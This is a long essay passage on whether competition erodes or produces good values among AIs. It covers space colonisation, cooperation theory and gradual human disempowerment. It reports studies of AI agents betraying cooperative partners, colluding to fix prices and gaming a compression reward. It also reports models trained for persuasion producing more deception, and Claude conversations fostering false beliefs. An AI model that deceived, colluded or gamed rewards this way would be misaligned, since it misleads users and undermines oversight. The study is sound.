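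Hanson's result depends on having many generations. With the 1% handicap in the previous section, the leisure-loving agents kept their majority for 457 generations. Sandberg describes a civilisation that sends probes from its home system directly to every reachable galaxy, where each probe sends more probes to every star in that galaxy. This takes only two generations, so selection would have very little time to change anyone's values. By his figures, the mass of one solar system would supply thousands of tonnes of probes, travelling at about 96% of the speed of light, for every star in the reachable universe.

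The locusts' other advantage is their willingness to burn more of their resources to travel faster. Sandberg calculates how much speed they would gain. If a civilisation makes a fraction f of its resources into probes and converts the rest perfectly into energy to launch them, the probes travel at √(1 − f²) times the speed of light. The last column below ignores the expansion of the universe.

| Share burned for launch | Speed, as a share of light speed | Delay behind light over a billion light-years |
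|---|---|---|
| 50% | 86.6% | 155 million years |
| 90% | 99.5% | 5 million years |
| 99% | 99.995% | 50,000 years |
| 99.9% | 99.99995% | 500 years |

Each step uses up most of the remaining probes and gains less time than the one before. Physics also limits how fast a probe can go, because at high speeds dust grains explode on impact and the thin gas between the stars heats the probe and damages its materials. Once both sides reach that limit, a locust can't gain speed by burning more resources. Sandberg concludes that the resources used for speed would be very small compared with those the probes could reach.

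He allows one important exception. Rivals at the speed limit might launch huge numbers of extra probes, each with a small chance of arriving first, and this could use up any amount of resources. Shulman's Eudaimonians would do this too while there were still galaxies to win. They would stop as the universe filled up and less was left to win, and they would have no reason to use up the last galaxies they settled.

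Sandberg's model also shows that a head start may matter far more than values. If two groups start from the same place and can see each other's plans, the one with more resources can send a faster probe to every target, so a group with 51% of the resources can win all the galaxies. This differs from the proportional shares in Christiano's example, but it favours whichever group is ahead, whether that group is good or bad.

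### Who could defend a galaxy

Patient civilisations also need to keep what they have settled while they turn to other things. *Defensive advantage* means that holding resources is much easier than seizing them. Sandberg assumes that it holds in space, because defenders could burn their own resources before an invader took them, and the invader would lose whatever it had spent on the attack. He notes that this deters only an invader that wants the resources, and that a locust that enjoyed seeing them burn, no matter who burned them, would welcome the threat.

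Distance gives defenders better protection. Andromeda, the nearest large galaxy, is about 2.5 million light-years away. A civilisation there could in principle aim an enormous laser at targets in the Milky Way, and the beam would arrive without warning. But the attackers would see their targets as they were 2.5 million years ago, and the beam would take another 2.5 million years to arrive. It could hit stars, whose paths are predictable, but would probably miss habitats that changed course at random.

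A projectile can steer towards its target, but it travels more slowly than light. At 90% of light speed, one from Andromeda would arrive about 280,000 years after the first light from its launch. Defenders could make it miss by giving it a small push early enough. An invasion fleet would have to slow down before it arrived, and its braking engines would be visible across the galaxy for thousands of years.

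These advantages shrink under other conditions. At 99.99% of light speed, warning time falls to 250 years, and defenders get even less if they miss the launch. An attacker with far more industry might send more projectiles than anyone could deflect. Within a single solar system, signals take only hours, and an enemy can predict the planets' orbits for millions of years. A civilisation might therefore be easy to destroy at the start, even if it could become almost impossible to conquer once it had settled the galaxy.

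Carlsmith is surprised by how confidently people tell him that war in space favours the defender. If it doesn't, peaceful civilisations would have to keep up with the locusts' weapons, and could not negotiate an end to the arms race because the locusts would like building weapons. One reader of the talk replied that a defensive advantage is perhaps 80% likely, so letting locusts compete freely would lose about 20% of the future's expected value. This calculation assumes that locusts would destroy nearly everything if attack is easier and almost nothing if defence is. The 80% is the reader's personal judgement, and the reader agreed that the remaining risk would justify serious precautions.

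The reader added two dangers that a defensive advantage does not remove. First, someone with few resources might be able to trigger *vacuum decay*, a hypothetical collapse of space into a lower-energy state that would spread at almost the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Second, civilisations that wanted to think first might be at a disadvantage in a race to launch probes. Judging by Sandberg's figures, a short delay need not set them back while technology is still improving. Over a billion light-years, probes that are faster by one part in a billion make up for a year's wait. Once nobody can build faster probes, a delay can no longer be made up this way.

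Others disagree about the wider danger of war between space colonies. Nautilus' *Why we should think twice about colonizing space* uses evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that spreading through the universe could make human annihilation more likely. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* responds that the prediction of a war of all against all is largely flawed, and warns that taking it too seriously could delay or prevent human flourishing in space.

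Locusts created by aliens would be a separate problem, since no rule made on Earth could prevent them. Carlsmith guesses that life is so rare that no aliens are within reach.

### Successors who may not share the plan

Shulman's patient probes must keep their purpose for billions of years. Error correction can confirm that a new machine has received exactly the same instructions as the old one, but not that a smarter machine, with a different design and new concepts, will interpret "a happy life" in the same way. An agent that cares about this must spend time checking, which an agent content for any successor to inherit its power doesn't have to do.

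Suppose two lineages of AIs keep redesigning themselves, and each redesign doubles their resources. The careless lineage takes ten months per redesign, and the careful one takes eleven because it tests whether its successor shares its values. After 110 months, the careless lineage has twice the resources of the careful one. After 1,100 months, or about 92 years, it has 1,024 times as much. Such testing can be a handicap even if both lineages are equally patient and neither spends anything on pleasure.

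The careless lineage is faster, but it risks losing its own goals. The descendants of a paperclip maximiser, for example, may lose interest in paperclips. Competition would therefore work against any fixed purpose, good or bad, and favour agents that want some successor to flourish but don't much mind which one. Those agents would not necessarily value happiness, but they would be less likely to turn the universe into paperclips.

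The handicap lasts only as long as redesign keeps producing better minds. When no better design is left to find, each mind can make exact copies of itself, and error correction is enough to preserve its values. The careful lineage might also find a way to test its successors using few resources, or refuse a redesign whose results it could not predict. Refusing would be dangerous if the new design gave rivals a large advantage in war.

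Christiano considers drift between generations the most obvious way strategy-stealing has failed in the past. A 16th-century nobleman could do little to make people today share his particular aims. Christiano worries less about future drift, partly because he thinks each generation owes the next some of the freedom it received. He also thought there was a good chance that machines would make most decisions within 60 years, so that handing power to successors would become optional. But if competition forces AIs to keep redesigning themselves, they too may have to hand power to successors they do not fully understand.

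### What would settle the question

Better measurements of interstellar dust could show how much speed a locust could gain by burning more resources. Most of the dust consists of tiny grains, but Sandberg cites results that suggest larger ones may be more common than astronomers expected. If so, the safe speed is lower, and a willingness to burn whole galaxies is less of an advantage. The number of generations depends on whether a probe can survive for billions of years and then build a working factory from whatever it finds. If it can't, colonists will have to travel in short hops, as in Hanson's model, and selection will act over many more generations.

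Whether settled civilisations can relax their defences depends on how well they can detect a cold, dark projectile and how unequal they are when they first meet. For minds still on Earth, the effort needed to check their successors matters more. Engineers can start measuring that effort now, because the same problem arises whenever one AI helps to design the next.

Timing also matters, because groups separated by millions of light-years cannot enforce rules on one another. Sandberg warns that they could waste an enormous amount unless they agree on good rules before they lose contact. He cites an estimate that using resources too early, before the universe has cooled, could reduce their value by a factor of 10^30. In a later account of his frontier, Hanson (2008) writes that whether colonists consume everything in their path or take care of it depends on how strongly our descendants coordinate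 "during a crucial era".

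## Whether competition can itself produce cooperation and kindness

Shulman and Christiano argue that agents with good values could keep up in a competition. Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that competition produced those values. He made this argument in a December 2025 talk at a San Diego workshop on life after AGI and published the transcript in January 2026.

Millidge responds to Alexander's essay on Moloch, in which Malthusian pressure strips minds of everything except the drive to grow. He points out that human ancestors lived under that pressure, as other species do, and argues that if it could only destroy values, it could not have produced creatures who love their friends. He also doubts Alexander's claim that spare resources protect good values. He thinks creatures with plenty to spare mostly drift at random into habits that neither help them survive nor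 have much value in themselves.

### Why competition does not make everyone alike

Millidge's first example is plankton, which remain extremely diverse even though they compete for the same sunlight and much of the ocean's surface is alike. Under these conditions, we might expect one perfect species to replace all the others.

One reason is that every organism has a limited supply of energy. A creature that puts more energy into armour has less for speed, so none can be best at everything. The same would hold for digital minds with limited hardware. If every job goes to whichever mind does it best, a mind that splits 100 units of hardware equally between law and engineering will lose both kinds of job to specialists that use all 100 units for one field.

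Another reason is *frequency-dependent selection*, where a type's success depends on how common it is. Suppose clients spend $1,000 a day on legal work and $1,000 on engineering, and 100 digital minds each specialise in one or the other. With 90 lawyers and 10 engineers, a lawyer earns about $11 a day and an engineer earns $100. Owners will copy engineers until there are as many engineers as lawyers, so neither type can drive out the other. In nature, predators and parasites have a similar effect, because a species that spreads becomes a better target. Millidge compares this to politics, where weaker parties band together against anyone who is about to take over.

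This is a good answer to the fear that competition ends with a single kind of agent, but a weaker one to Bostrom, because the society without conscious beings that he describes is already varied and intricate. Agents can be diverse without valuing anything, as plankton presumably are. Frequency-dependent selection would protect minds that enjoy music only if being rare made them earn more. Millidge therefore also needs to explain why competition would favour kindness.

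### Groups that punish cheats

Cooperation is a strong competitive strategy because a group that works together can usually beat individuals who fight one another. Millidge thinks the main human drives evolved to make such groups possible. Affection binds people who help each other. Anger leads them to punish cheats, and envy makes them resist anyone who is becoming too powerful to punish. Over many generations, societies turned these drives into ideas they could teach, such as duty, honour and justice.

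A cheat inside a cooperative group can still do better than its honest members, so the group needs a way to deter cheating. *The competitive advantage of sanctioning institutions revisited* (Lo Iacono, Przepiorka and colleagues, 2023) tested whether groups that do this draw members away from groups that don't. It repeated an earlier experiment, this time with 1,008 people in seven European cities.

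Participants played in sets of twelve for 30 rounds. In each round they first chose between a community that allowed punishments and rewards and one that did not. Each person then received 20 tokens and could put any number into a common pot, which the experimenters multiplied by 1.6 and divided equally within the community. In a community of twelve, each token contributed returned only about 0.13 tokens to the giver, so each person gained by keeping their tokens, although everyone would have been better off if all had contributed. In the community with punishment, members could then spend one token to take three away from someone else.

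By the last round, 64% to 97% of participants, depending on the city, had chosen the community with punishment. In Zurich, its members contributed an average of 19.8 tokens and earned about 50 in that round, while members of the other community contributed 2.0 and earned 41. The results met all the criteria for a successful replication in five cities. In Oxford and Warsaw, the difference in earnings could have been due to chance.

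The experiment supports Millidge's claim that groups able to punish cheats can outgrow groups that cannot. But the participants were human and already disliked cheats, so the experiment doesn't show that competition would create such feelings in agents that began without them.

### How likely another meeting must be

The *prisoner's dilemma* is a simple model of the temptation to cheat. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or betray the other. In the version described in *Reputation, a universal currency for human social interactions*, each player earns €3 if both cooperate and €1 if both betray. If only one betrays, that player earns €5 and the other earns nothing. If they play only once, each player earns more by betraying, whatever the other does.

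This changes when players meet repeatedly, because they can respond to each other's earlier moves. One strategy, *tit for tat*, cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. It won a computer tournament organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod.

Suppose that after every round there is a probability w of another. Against an opponent playing tit for tat, a player who always cooperates expects to earn 3 + 3w + 3w² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − w). A player who always betrays earns 5 in the first round and 1 in every later round, for an expected total of 5 + w/(1 − w). Cooperating earns more if w is greater than (5 − 3)/(5 − 1), or one half.

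A more careful cheat could alternate, betraying in one round and cooperating in the next to win back the other player's trust. This cheat earns 5, then 0, then 5 again, for an expected total of 5/(1 − w²). Cooperating every round earns more only if w is greater than (5 − 3)/(3 − 0), or two thirds, which means more than three meetings on average.

| Chance of another round | Always cooperate | Always betray | Alternate |
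|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | €3.75 | €5.25 | €5.21 |
| 50% | €6.00 | €6.00 | €6.67 |
| 67% | €9.00 | €7.00 | €9.00 |
| 90% | €30.00 | €14.00 | €26.32 |

The threshold depends on how tempting betrayal is. If the reward for betraying a cooperator rose from €5 to €5.70, the chance of another round would have to exceed 90%. If both players knew which round was the last, cooperation could break down completely. Neither would have a reason to cooperate in that round, so neither would have one in the round before it, and so on back to the first.

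Cooperation can also spread from a small beginning. Suppose a few tit-for-tat players enter a large population of players who always betray, and the chance of another round is 90%. Each betrayer earns €10 from another betrayer. A newcomer earns €9 from a betrayer, because it loses the first round, but €30 from another newcomer. Newcomers therefore do better than betrayers if more than about 5% of the newcomers' meetings are with other newcomers. Axelrod and the biologist William Hamilton concluded in *The evolution of cooperation* (1981) that reciprocity can start in an asocial world and resist invasion once it is established.

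A strategy like tit for tat doesn't require kindness, since a programmer could write it in a few lines of code. Millidge argues that creatures with limited foresight came to follow such strategies by having feelings and moral rules.

### Whether AIs would meet the conditions

Millidge thinks competition produces cooperation only in some circumstances. He lists conditions that made cooperation advantageous for humans, and doubts whether AIs would meet all of them.

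Roughly equal power matters because a group cannot punish a member who is stronger than everyone else combined. Millidge notes that a leader can be stronger than any other member and still be far from stronger than all of them together, in which case a coalition can restrain it. Competing AIs might therefore keep one another in check, but humans may not be powerful enough to belong to such a coalition. One participant in the online discussion of the talk pointed out that people have learned to cooperate with others of similar power, but that their treatment of other species is not encouraging.

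Cooperation also requires gains from trade. People want many things at different times, so they can usually find something to exchange. An AI that cared only about paperclips would have less to offer one that cared only about staplers, since both would want the same metal. They could still gain by avoiding a war, like the civilisations in the previous section that agreed to expand slowly.

AIs could have much better memories than people, who often forget old wrongs, so reputation could be effective in far larger groups. According to *Culture and group-functional punishment behaviour*, knowing everyone's reputation becomes much harder as a group grows, which limits how far reputation can explain cooperation in large human societies. AIs could also share what they know. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026) studies public gossip among self-interested AI agents in a game where the recipient of a gift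 can never repay the giver. Giving can still benefit the giver if others hear about it and are more generous to the giver later. But reputation requires a lasting identity, so a program that can restart under a new name can escape its record.

In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated anonymous agents that could not communicate. They instructed three language models to write either selfish or public-spirited strategies for games in which individual and group interests conflict. They then simulated 512 users who chose between selfish and public-spirited assistants and tended to copy more successful users. When the assistants played in groups of 64, only 9% to 19% of users ended up with public-spirited ones, depending on the game. On a scale from the worst possible total payoff (0%) to the best (100%), the outcomes scored between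 4% and 23%. In groups of four, 18% to 56% of users ended up with public-spirited assistants, and the outcomes scored between 57% and 91%.

Agents that meet repeatedly in pairs do better. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used the same payoffs as the example above, with 1,000 rounds per match. Four language models wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies in response to three styles of prompt, and the types that earned more spread through a small population. When all three types started equally common, cooperative agents took over most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt, and neutral agents did in the other two. But when each move had a 10% chance of being reversed, aggressive agents won more often in all 12. A move reversed by accident looks like a betrayal, and a strategy like tit for tat will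 retaliate.

Better communication could reduce such misunderstandings. Millidge expects that AIs could send each other their internal states directly instead of putting everything into words, and could inspect each other's code for signs of deception. But he thinks that if nobody could cheat, many of the values that exist to prevent cheating would no longer have a purpose. Cooperation among AIs could also harm everyone else. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (2024) gives the example of agents for different firms colluding to manipulate prices.

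Agents that communicate this well might merge. Trust and trade require separate parties, so the usual theory of cooperation would no longer apply. Millidge speculates that a merged mind would need values broad enough to attract the agents that joined it, which might make it more humane than an AI with a single arbitrary goal. He also says merging could end in a singleton. A merged mind would have to stop its parts from multiplying for their own benefit, a danger he compares to cancer.

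### Minds that calculate when to betray

The last condition is limited computing power. People cannot work out the consequences of every theft, so they learn a general rule against stealing. A mind that could calculate exactly when it would gain from betrayal would not need the rule. Millidge allows that such minds might never gain from betrayal, in which case their society would look civilised. But he thinks they would not have values in the sense that moral philosophers mean.

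Early reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer, give some support to this worry. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) had models play a one-round prisoner's dilemma 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, while its reasoning model o1 cooperated 16 times. Betrayal is the self-interested choice in a single round, so this was not necessarily a mistake. But in a ten-round game with a common pot, groups of four o1 models earned an average of 740 points, compared with 3,932 for groups of four GPT-4o models. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by taking advantage of their contributions.

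More reasoning did not have this effect on every model. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma 100 times without extended reasoning and 96 times with it. This suggests that the effect of reasoning depends a lot on how a model was trained. The models are also old by the standards of late 2026, so the results show that reasoning can undermine cooperation, but not that it always does.

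In the discussion of the talk, one critic argued that a mind would not need extraordinary computing power to abandon a rule that had been useful, since people do this all the time. A child learns to ask a parent for a lift, and stops when the habit is no longer useful. If an AI is friendly only because friendship is useful, it will drop its friends when they stop being useful. The critic cared about people who value their friends for their own sake, and saw no reason to think competition among AIs would favour such feelings.

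An AI's ability to copy itself makes affection even less likely to be the winning strategy. A human who wants help must find other people and earn their trust, whereas an AI that gets more chips can run more copies of itself. Copies with the same goal could work together without affection, much as the cells of a body do. Even when the AI needed outsiders, it could reason that it should keep its promises to them, without feeling any affection for them.

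The critic supported this with the example of an AI rewarded for compressing data, which means finding patterns that let it describe the data more briefly. Such an AI might do some science or make some art, since both can reveal patterns. But it would score far higher by building a machine that encrypts endless strings of zeros and then reveals the key. Similarly, love and play may help an agent more than doing nothing would, but still be far from the best strategies available to it.

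The objection is strongest where designs are free to change. Evolution must build on the bodies and brains that animals already have, while an engineer can replace a drive with something that uses fewer resources. A reply in defence of the talk conceded much of this, saying that competition can produce goodness, as it did in humans, but does not always do so, and that widespread cooperation among AIs need not include people.

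### Descent from a few human-trained models

A separate argument, posted online in 2026, is that real AIs come from only part of the range of possible minds. Its author agrees that if many equally intelligent agents, picked at random from the whole range, competed under Malthusian conditions, ruthless ones would probably win and humanity would be doomed. But only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, and they build on methods that already work. Smaller developers often copy the leaders or train on their models' output. The first superintelligence is therefore likely to be a recognisable descendant of Claude or ChatGPT.

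Millidge argues that AI models already understand ideas such as fairness and duty well, because developers train them on human writing that is full of these ideas. He also thinks that if most AIs have decent values, they will have strong reasons to unite against the few that do not.

A little evidence suggests that behaviour carries over from one model to the next. With the simplest prompt and no accidental moves, Zúñiga Bolívar found that cooperative agents took over in 49% of runs with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 49% with its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Aggressive agents took over in 2% of runs with Sonnet 4.6 and 4% with 3.5 Sonnet. But two Google models differed substantially from each other, so a shared developer does not guarantee similar behaviour.

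A good starting point also does not prevent later selection. A rare type can take over if it multiplies faster, as in the example of one eager copier among a billion minds. Even under the 2026 argument, people could still create a Malthusian world, for example by releasing agents with virus-like instructions onto the internet or giving them capital to compete with. Developers might also fail to give the first superintelligence good values.

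### The Moloch's Bargain experiment

Training for competitive success can change a model's behaviour even if its developers start with good intentions. El and Zou (2025) tested this in *Moloch's Bargain* with two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The models wrote sales pitches for real products, campaign statements for real candidates, and social media posts about real news stories. GPT-4o-mini simulated an audience of 20 people with different biographies, who compared messages in pairs and chose the one they preferred.

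El and Zou trained the models in two ways. One taught a model to imitate the messages that most of the audience had preferred, and the other also taught it to predict the audience's comments. They then compared each trained model with its original version on new material, and used GPT-4o to look for false or harmful content. They had instructed the models to stay truthful.

In the abstract for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, El and Zou report that a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing. The 6.3% is the difference between the 56.3% of contests that trained Llama won and the 50% expected from evenly matched models. The 14.0% is a relative increase, from 2.28% of pitches to 2.60%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. The two figures also come from different training methods, as the table shows.

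| Content checked | Model and training | Contests won | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, preferred messages | 56.3% | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Deceptive sales pitches | Llama, messages and comments | 55.9% | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Deceptive sales pitches | Qwen, preferred messages | 50.1% | 0.91% | 1.43% |
| Election disinformation | Llama, messages and comments | 54.9% | 5.08% | 6.41% |
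| Election disinformation | Qwen, preferred messages | 52.4% | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, messages and comments | 57.5% | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama, messages and comments | 52.4% | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The largest change was in Qwen's social media posts, where disinformation rose by 188.6%. Some of the errors were small. One post raised the death toll of a bombing from 78 to 80, and one sales pitch described a watch case as silicone although the product description did not mention the material.

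The gain in persuasiveness carried over to real people, who preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons. The increase in harmful content was less consistent. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with profiles listing age, income and similar facts, deceptive pitches and populist rhetoric still increased on average. Election disinformation did not change on average, and encouragement of harmful behaviour fell slightly.

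The experiment shows that training a model to win approval can make it less truthful, even when nobody asks it to lie, but it does not show that the lying won the approval. Under one method, Qwen's deceptive pitches increased by more than half while its sales hardly changed, and Llama's social media posts became more popular as they contained less disinformation. Some of the harm may therefore be a side effect of the training.

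It also provides little evidence about long-run selection, because each model went through its training material only once and the audience could not punish a liar. The simulated customers never received the product, returned to the same seller or warned anyone else. Each sale was in effect a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, in which Millidge would also expect cheating. El and Zou suggest that real users might penalise invented claims because they can draw on outside knowledge.

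A longer experiment could let customers discover false claims, publish reviews and avoid dishonest sellers, while the most successful sellers produced the next generation. It would support Millidge if the sellers became honest in general, and his critics if they learned to lie only when customers could not find out.

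## Whether people keep political influence when their work is not needed

Even if competing AIs learn to keep one another in check, humans may be too weak to take part. But humans start with a large advantage, because they hold every public office, own every company and cast every vote. They could keep all these formal powers, however, and still slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation, a process called *gradual disempowerment*.

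In *Position*, first circulated in January 2025 as *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that these three systems have served people partly because the systems could not run without people. That reason disappears once machines can replace people everywhere. People could then lose their influence even if no AI seeks power or disobeys its owner. They think the loss could be permanent and even end in extinction, because people need a lot of resources to live well.

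### Three systems that have needed people

People have economic influence as workers, who can strike, and as customers, who can refuse to buy. Household spending makes up about two thirds of the American economy, so most firms must ultimately help make something people want. If wages fall and firms run by AI buy mainly from one another, production will shift toward what those firms need, such as chips and electricity.

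Culture has depended on people to invent ideas, pass them on and live by them. A belief that left its followers unable to work or feed themselves tended to die out with them. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, calls it a great point that cultural evolution has so far stayed within the range that keeps people productive, and therefore alive. When machines do the work, a society could become richer while its people take up ideas that harm them.

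AI can already change political opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models discuss political issues with nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model to persuade made it more convincing, but the methods that worked best also tended to make its claims less accurate.

States have needed people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. In 1918, near the end of a war for which it had conscripted millions, Britain gave the vote to nearly all adult men and many women over 30. Paying taxes also gives people leverage. Rich countries raise about half their tax revenue from personal income taxes and social security contributions, so a government that collects $100 billion a month would lose about $50 billion for each month of a complete general strike. If taxes on AI companies supplied 95% of its revenue, the strike would cost it at most $5 billion a month, and AI would keep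 the power stations running.

Being needed does not by itself give people political influence. Slave-owners depended on the work of their slaves, who had no vote and could not safely refuse to work. People gain influence from being needed only when they can withhold their work, and usually only when they can do it together. So history supports a limited version of the argument, in which losing economic leverage removes one important source of political power.

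People could lose political influence even while elections continue. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) connects AI advice with three classic accounts of power. Robert Dahl defined power as getting someone to do what they would not otherwise do. Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz added the power to keep options from being considered, and Steven Lukes added the power to shape what people want, so that they feel no grievance. If an AI drafts every bill and gives a minister three options, the minister still chooses and signs, but the AI has decided which policies the minister never considers.

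### How losses could spread

When the economy, the government or culture harms people, they can usually use one of the other two to protect themselves. If companies mistreat workers, voters can demand a new law, and if a government abuses its power, newspapers and churches can turn the public against it. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this defence fails when all three are under the same pressure.

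Suppose a company replaces most of its staff with AI and its profits rise. It spends some of the money on lobbying for looser rules and on advertising that presents human decision-makers as slow and unreliable. The public becomes more willing to accept automated services, so the government automates its own offices. As wages shrink, the government relies more on the company's taxes and grows reluctant to regulate it. The company then has more money to spend on politics.

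One sceptic asked why the three systems would not keep one another healthy instead, since they start out serving people fairly well. Voters who still have money and free media could stop the company at its first step. Feedback between systems can amplify a change in either direction, so the argument works only if something makes the first changes harmful. Kulveit and his co-authors say competition does this, because companies and governments that keep slower, more expensive humans in charge fall behind those that don't. Their argument therefore relies on the same pressure as the last step of Bostrom's, in which no local power can opt out.

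### States that live on oil

Some governments already get most of their income from a source, such as oil, that requires little work from their citizens. Before oil, the rulers of Kuwait relied on merchant families for money, and in 1938 the merchants pressed the ruler into accepting an elected council. He dissolved it within months. After oil exports began in 1946, the ruler no longer needed the merchants' money. The political scientist Jill Crystal has described how the merchants gave up their claim to a share in government in return for a share of the new wealth.

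This is one form of the *resource curse*, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to have worse governments or slower growth than their wealth would suggest. The political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even outside the Middle East. He found some support for three explanations: oil governments can buy support with low taxes and generous spending, they can spend more on repression, and their people are less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs in which workers have often organised. Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine coined the term "intelligence curse" in 2025 for a similar effect from AI.

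Other researchers doubt that oil is the cause. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) followed countries over much longer periods, some from before they produced any oil, and found no general tendency for them to become more authoritarian as they came to rely on it. Countries that were already badly governed might have come to rely on oil because they developed little else to sell. Jørgen Andersen and Ross (2014) replied that foreign companies kept most of the profits until the 1970s, and they found the harmful effect again when they looked separately at the years after governments had taken control of the oil. On this evidence, oil money probably helps autocrats stay in power, but whether it turns democracies into autocracies is less clear.

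Norway is the best-known counterexample. It had a constitution from 1814 and votes for all adults from 1913, and companies didn't find a large oil field off its coast until 1969. Its parliament put much of the revenue into a public fund and remained accountable to voters. Botswana already had an elected government when it discovered its main diamond deposits shortly after independence in 1966, and it has held regular elections ever since. In 2024 the party that had governed since independence lost and gave up power peacefully. Venezuela is a harder case because it was already a major oil exporter when it became a democracy in 1958, and it lost that democracy decades later.

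These cases suggest that institutions are more likely to survive a windfall if they are in place before the money arrives. Norway's democracy survived its windfall, but this is only a partial test of what would happen under full automation. Most Norwegian adults have jobs and pay taxes, and the state needs them as nurses, police officers and soldiers.

Qatar is closer to that condition. Foreigners make up nearly nine tenths of its residents and do most of the work, but have no vote. Citizens receive generous benefits and secure public jobs, yet have little power over the government. Their position suggests that people can lose political influence, or never gain it, and still live comfortably for a long time. The analogy is imperfect because Qatar's rulers belong to the same society as the citizens they support, while an administration run by AI might have no such tie.

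### Signs in conversations with Claude

The largest study of disempowerment in actual AI use concerns individuals rather than politics. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's assistant Claude in one week of December 2025. Sharma and McCain were at Anthropic at the time, and their two co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had worked on the original paper about gradual disempowerment.

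Under one definition, a conversation with an AI disempowers someone if it leads them to believe something false, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. For example, a resident might be deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI might wrongly tell her that the land is only scrub, or pressure her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest. If she is short of time and asks it to write her public comment, the comment might misstate her position.

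Researchers can rarely tell from a transcript what a person truly values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for these harms. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model rated the rest from none to severe, then summarised groups of similar cases so the researchers could look for patterns without reading private chats.

Severe potential for false beliefs was the most common of the three severe patterns, appearing in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At 100 million conversations a day, that would be 76,000. In some of these chats, Claude told users that ordinary coincidences proved a conspiracy against them. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three harms appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle and 5% of those on society and culture. The rate was below 1% in software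 development, which made up about 40% of use.

The researchers also looked for signs that harm had occurred. In 0.048% of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had ended relationships or prepared public announcements because of them. In 0.018%, users seemed to have acted against their own values. Some had sent a message that Claude wrote and then regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because most people who regret following advice do not go back and say so.

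Users often like the conversations that carry these risks. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 rated conversations, users rated those with moderate or severe potential for harm positively more often than average. They rated conversations in which they had acted against their values positively less often than average, but still favoured those in which they had adopted false beliefs. A company that trained its models on such ratings could therefore encourage dependence unintentionally. However, in a test on 360 artificial prompts, a model that Anthropic had trained to judge answers for helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness did not strongly favour or discourage the risky answers.

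The share of rated conversations with these risks rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not say why, since the people who leave ratings may have changed, or users may have become more willing to discuss personal problems.

The study covers one company's product and looks at each conversation separately, so it can't show whether a person slowly stops making their own decisions. The ratings are also rough. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but that is a lenient test because the scale has only four levels. The study also doesn't measure whether anybody lost influence over a government or a company. But it shows that some people willingly hand over their judgement and enjoy doing so, which makes the cultural part of the argument more plausible.

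Sharma and colleagues suggest that individual losses could add up through competition. Before AIs compete with people directly, teams of people and AIs will compete with people working alone. If the teams win because they are faster, but their work reflects their human members' values less well, important work will gradually come to reflect human values less, even while people still do part of it.

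### Whether people would fight back

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one treat people as onlookers. They describe many ways one harm makes the next more likely, but hardly any in which a harm provokes resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's displaced workers include highly skilled professionals, who may be better able to organise.

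People also respond to events they only expect. A false rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. A widely believed prediction that AI will take over could have the opposite effect, by leading people to prevent it. The expectation of superhuman AI could cause a sudden social change, even before the technology exists, that is strong enough to redirect how people develop or govern it. Jedlička calls such a change a *social singularity*.

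He also doubts that the outcome would be the same everywhere. The European Union has strong labour protections and stricter AI laws, China's ruling party keeps tight control of companies, and the United States has relied more on voluntary rules. Some societies might limit AI while others became dependent on it. Within a society, people who made their living from AI or were attached to an AI companion might defend the system against those who had lost their jobs or felt controlled.

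This is a good reason to doubt that people would lose influence smoothly, but resistance does not always succeed. Jedlička admits that the machine-breakers had little lasting effect and that a failed revolt can strengthen the people in power. He also accepts that the gradual scenario could hold for a long time before unrest broke out.

Protest might be much less effective by then. American screenwriters stopped work for 148 days in 2023 and won contracts that limit the use of AI. They won because the studios still needed writers. The tsar lost control of Petrograd in 1917 when soldiers refused to keep firing on crowds and joined them. Kulveit and his co-authors expect governments to have AI-run security forces, which might never refuse an order. The resistance Jedlička describes is therefore most likely to work early, while employers need workers and governments need soldiers. Differences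 between countries may also disappear if those that limit AI fall behind their rivals.

### Whether votes, law and property would hold

Some critics think people could keep their rights without economic leverage. Any individual is already helpless against the rest of society, but the law protects them. Retired people do little paid work, yet they live on pensions and investments, and politicians compete for their votes. Humans might likewise live on what they own while machines do the work.

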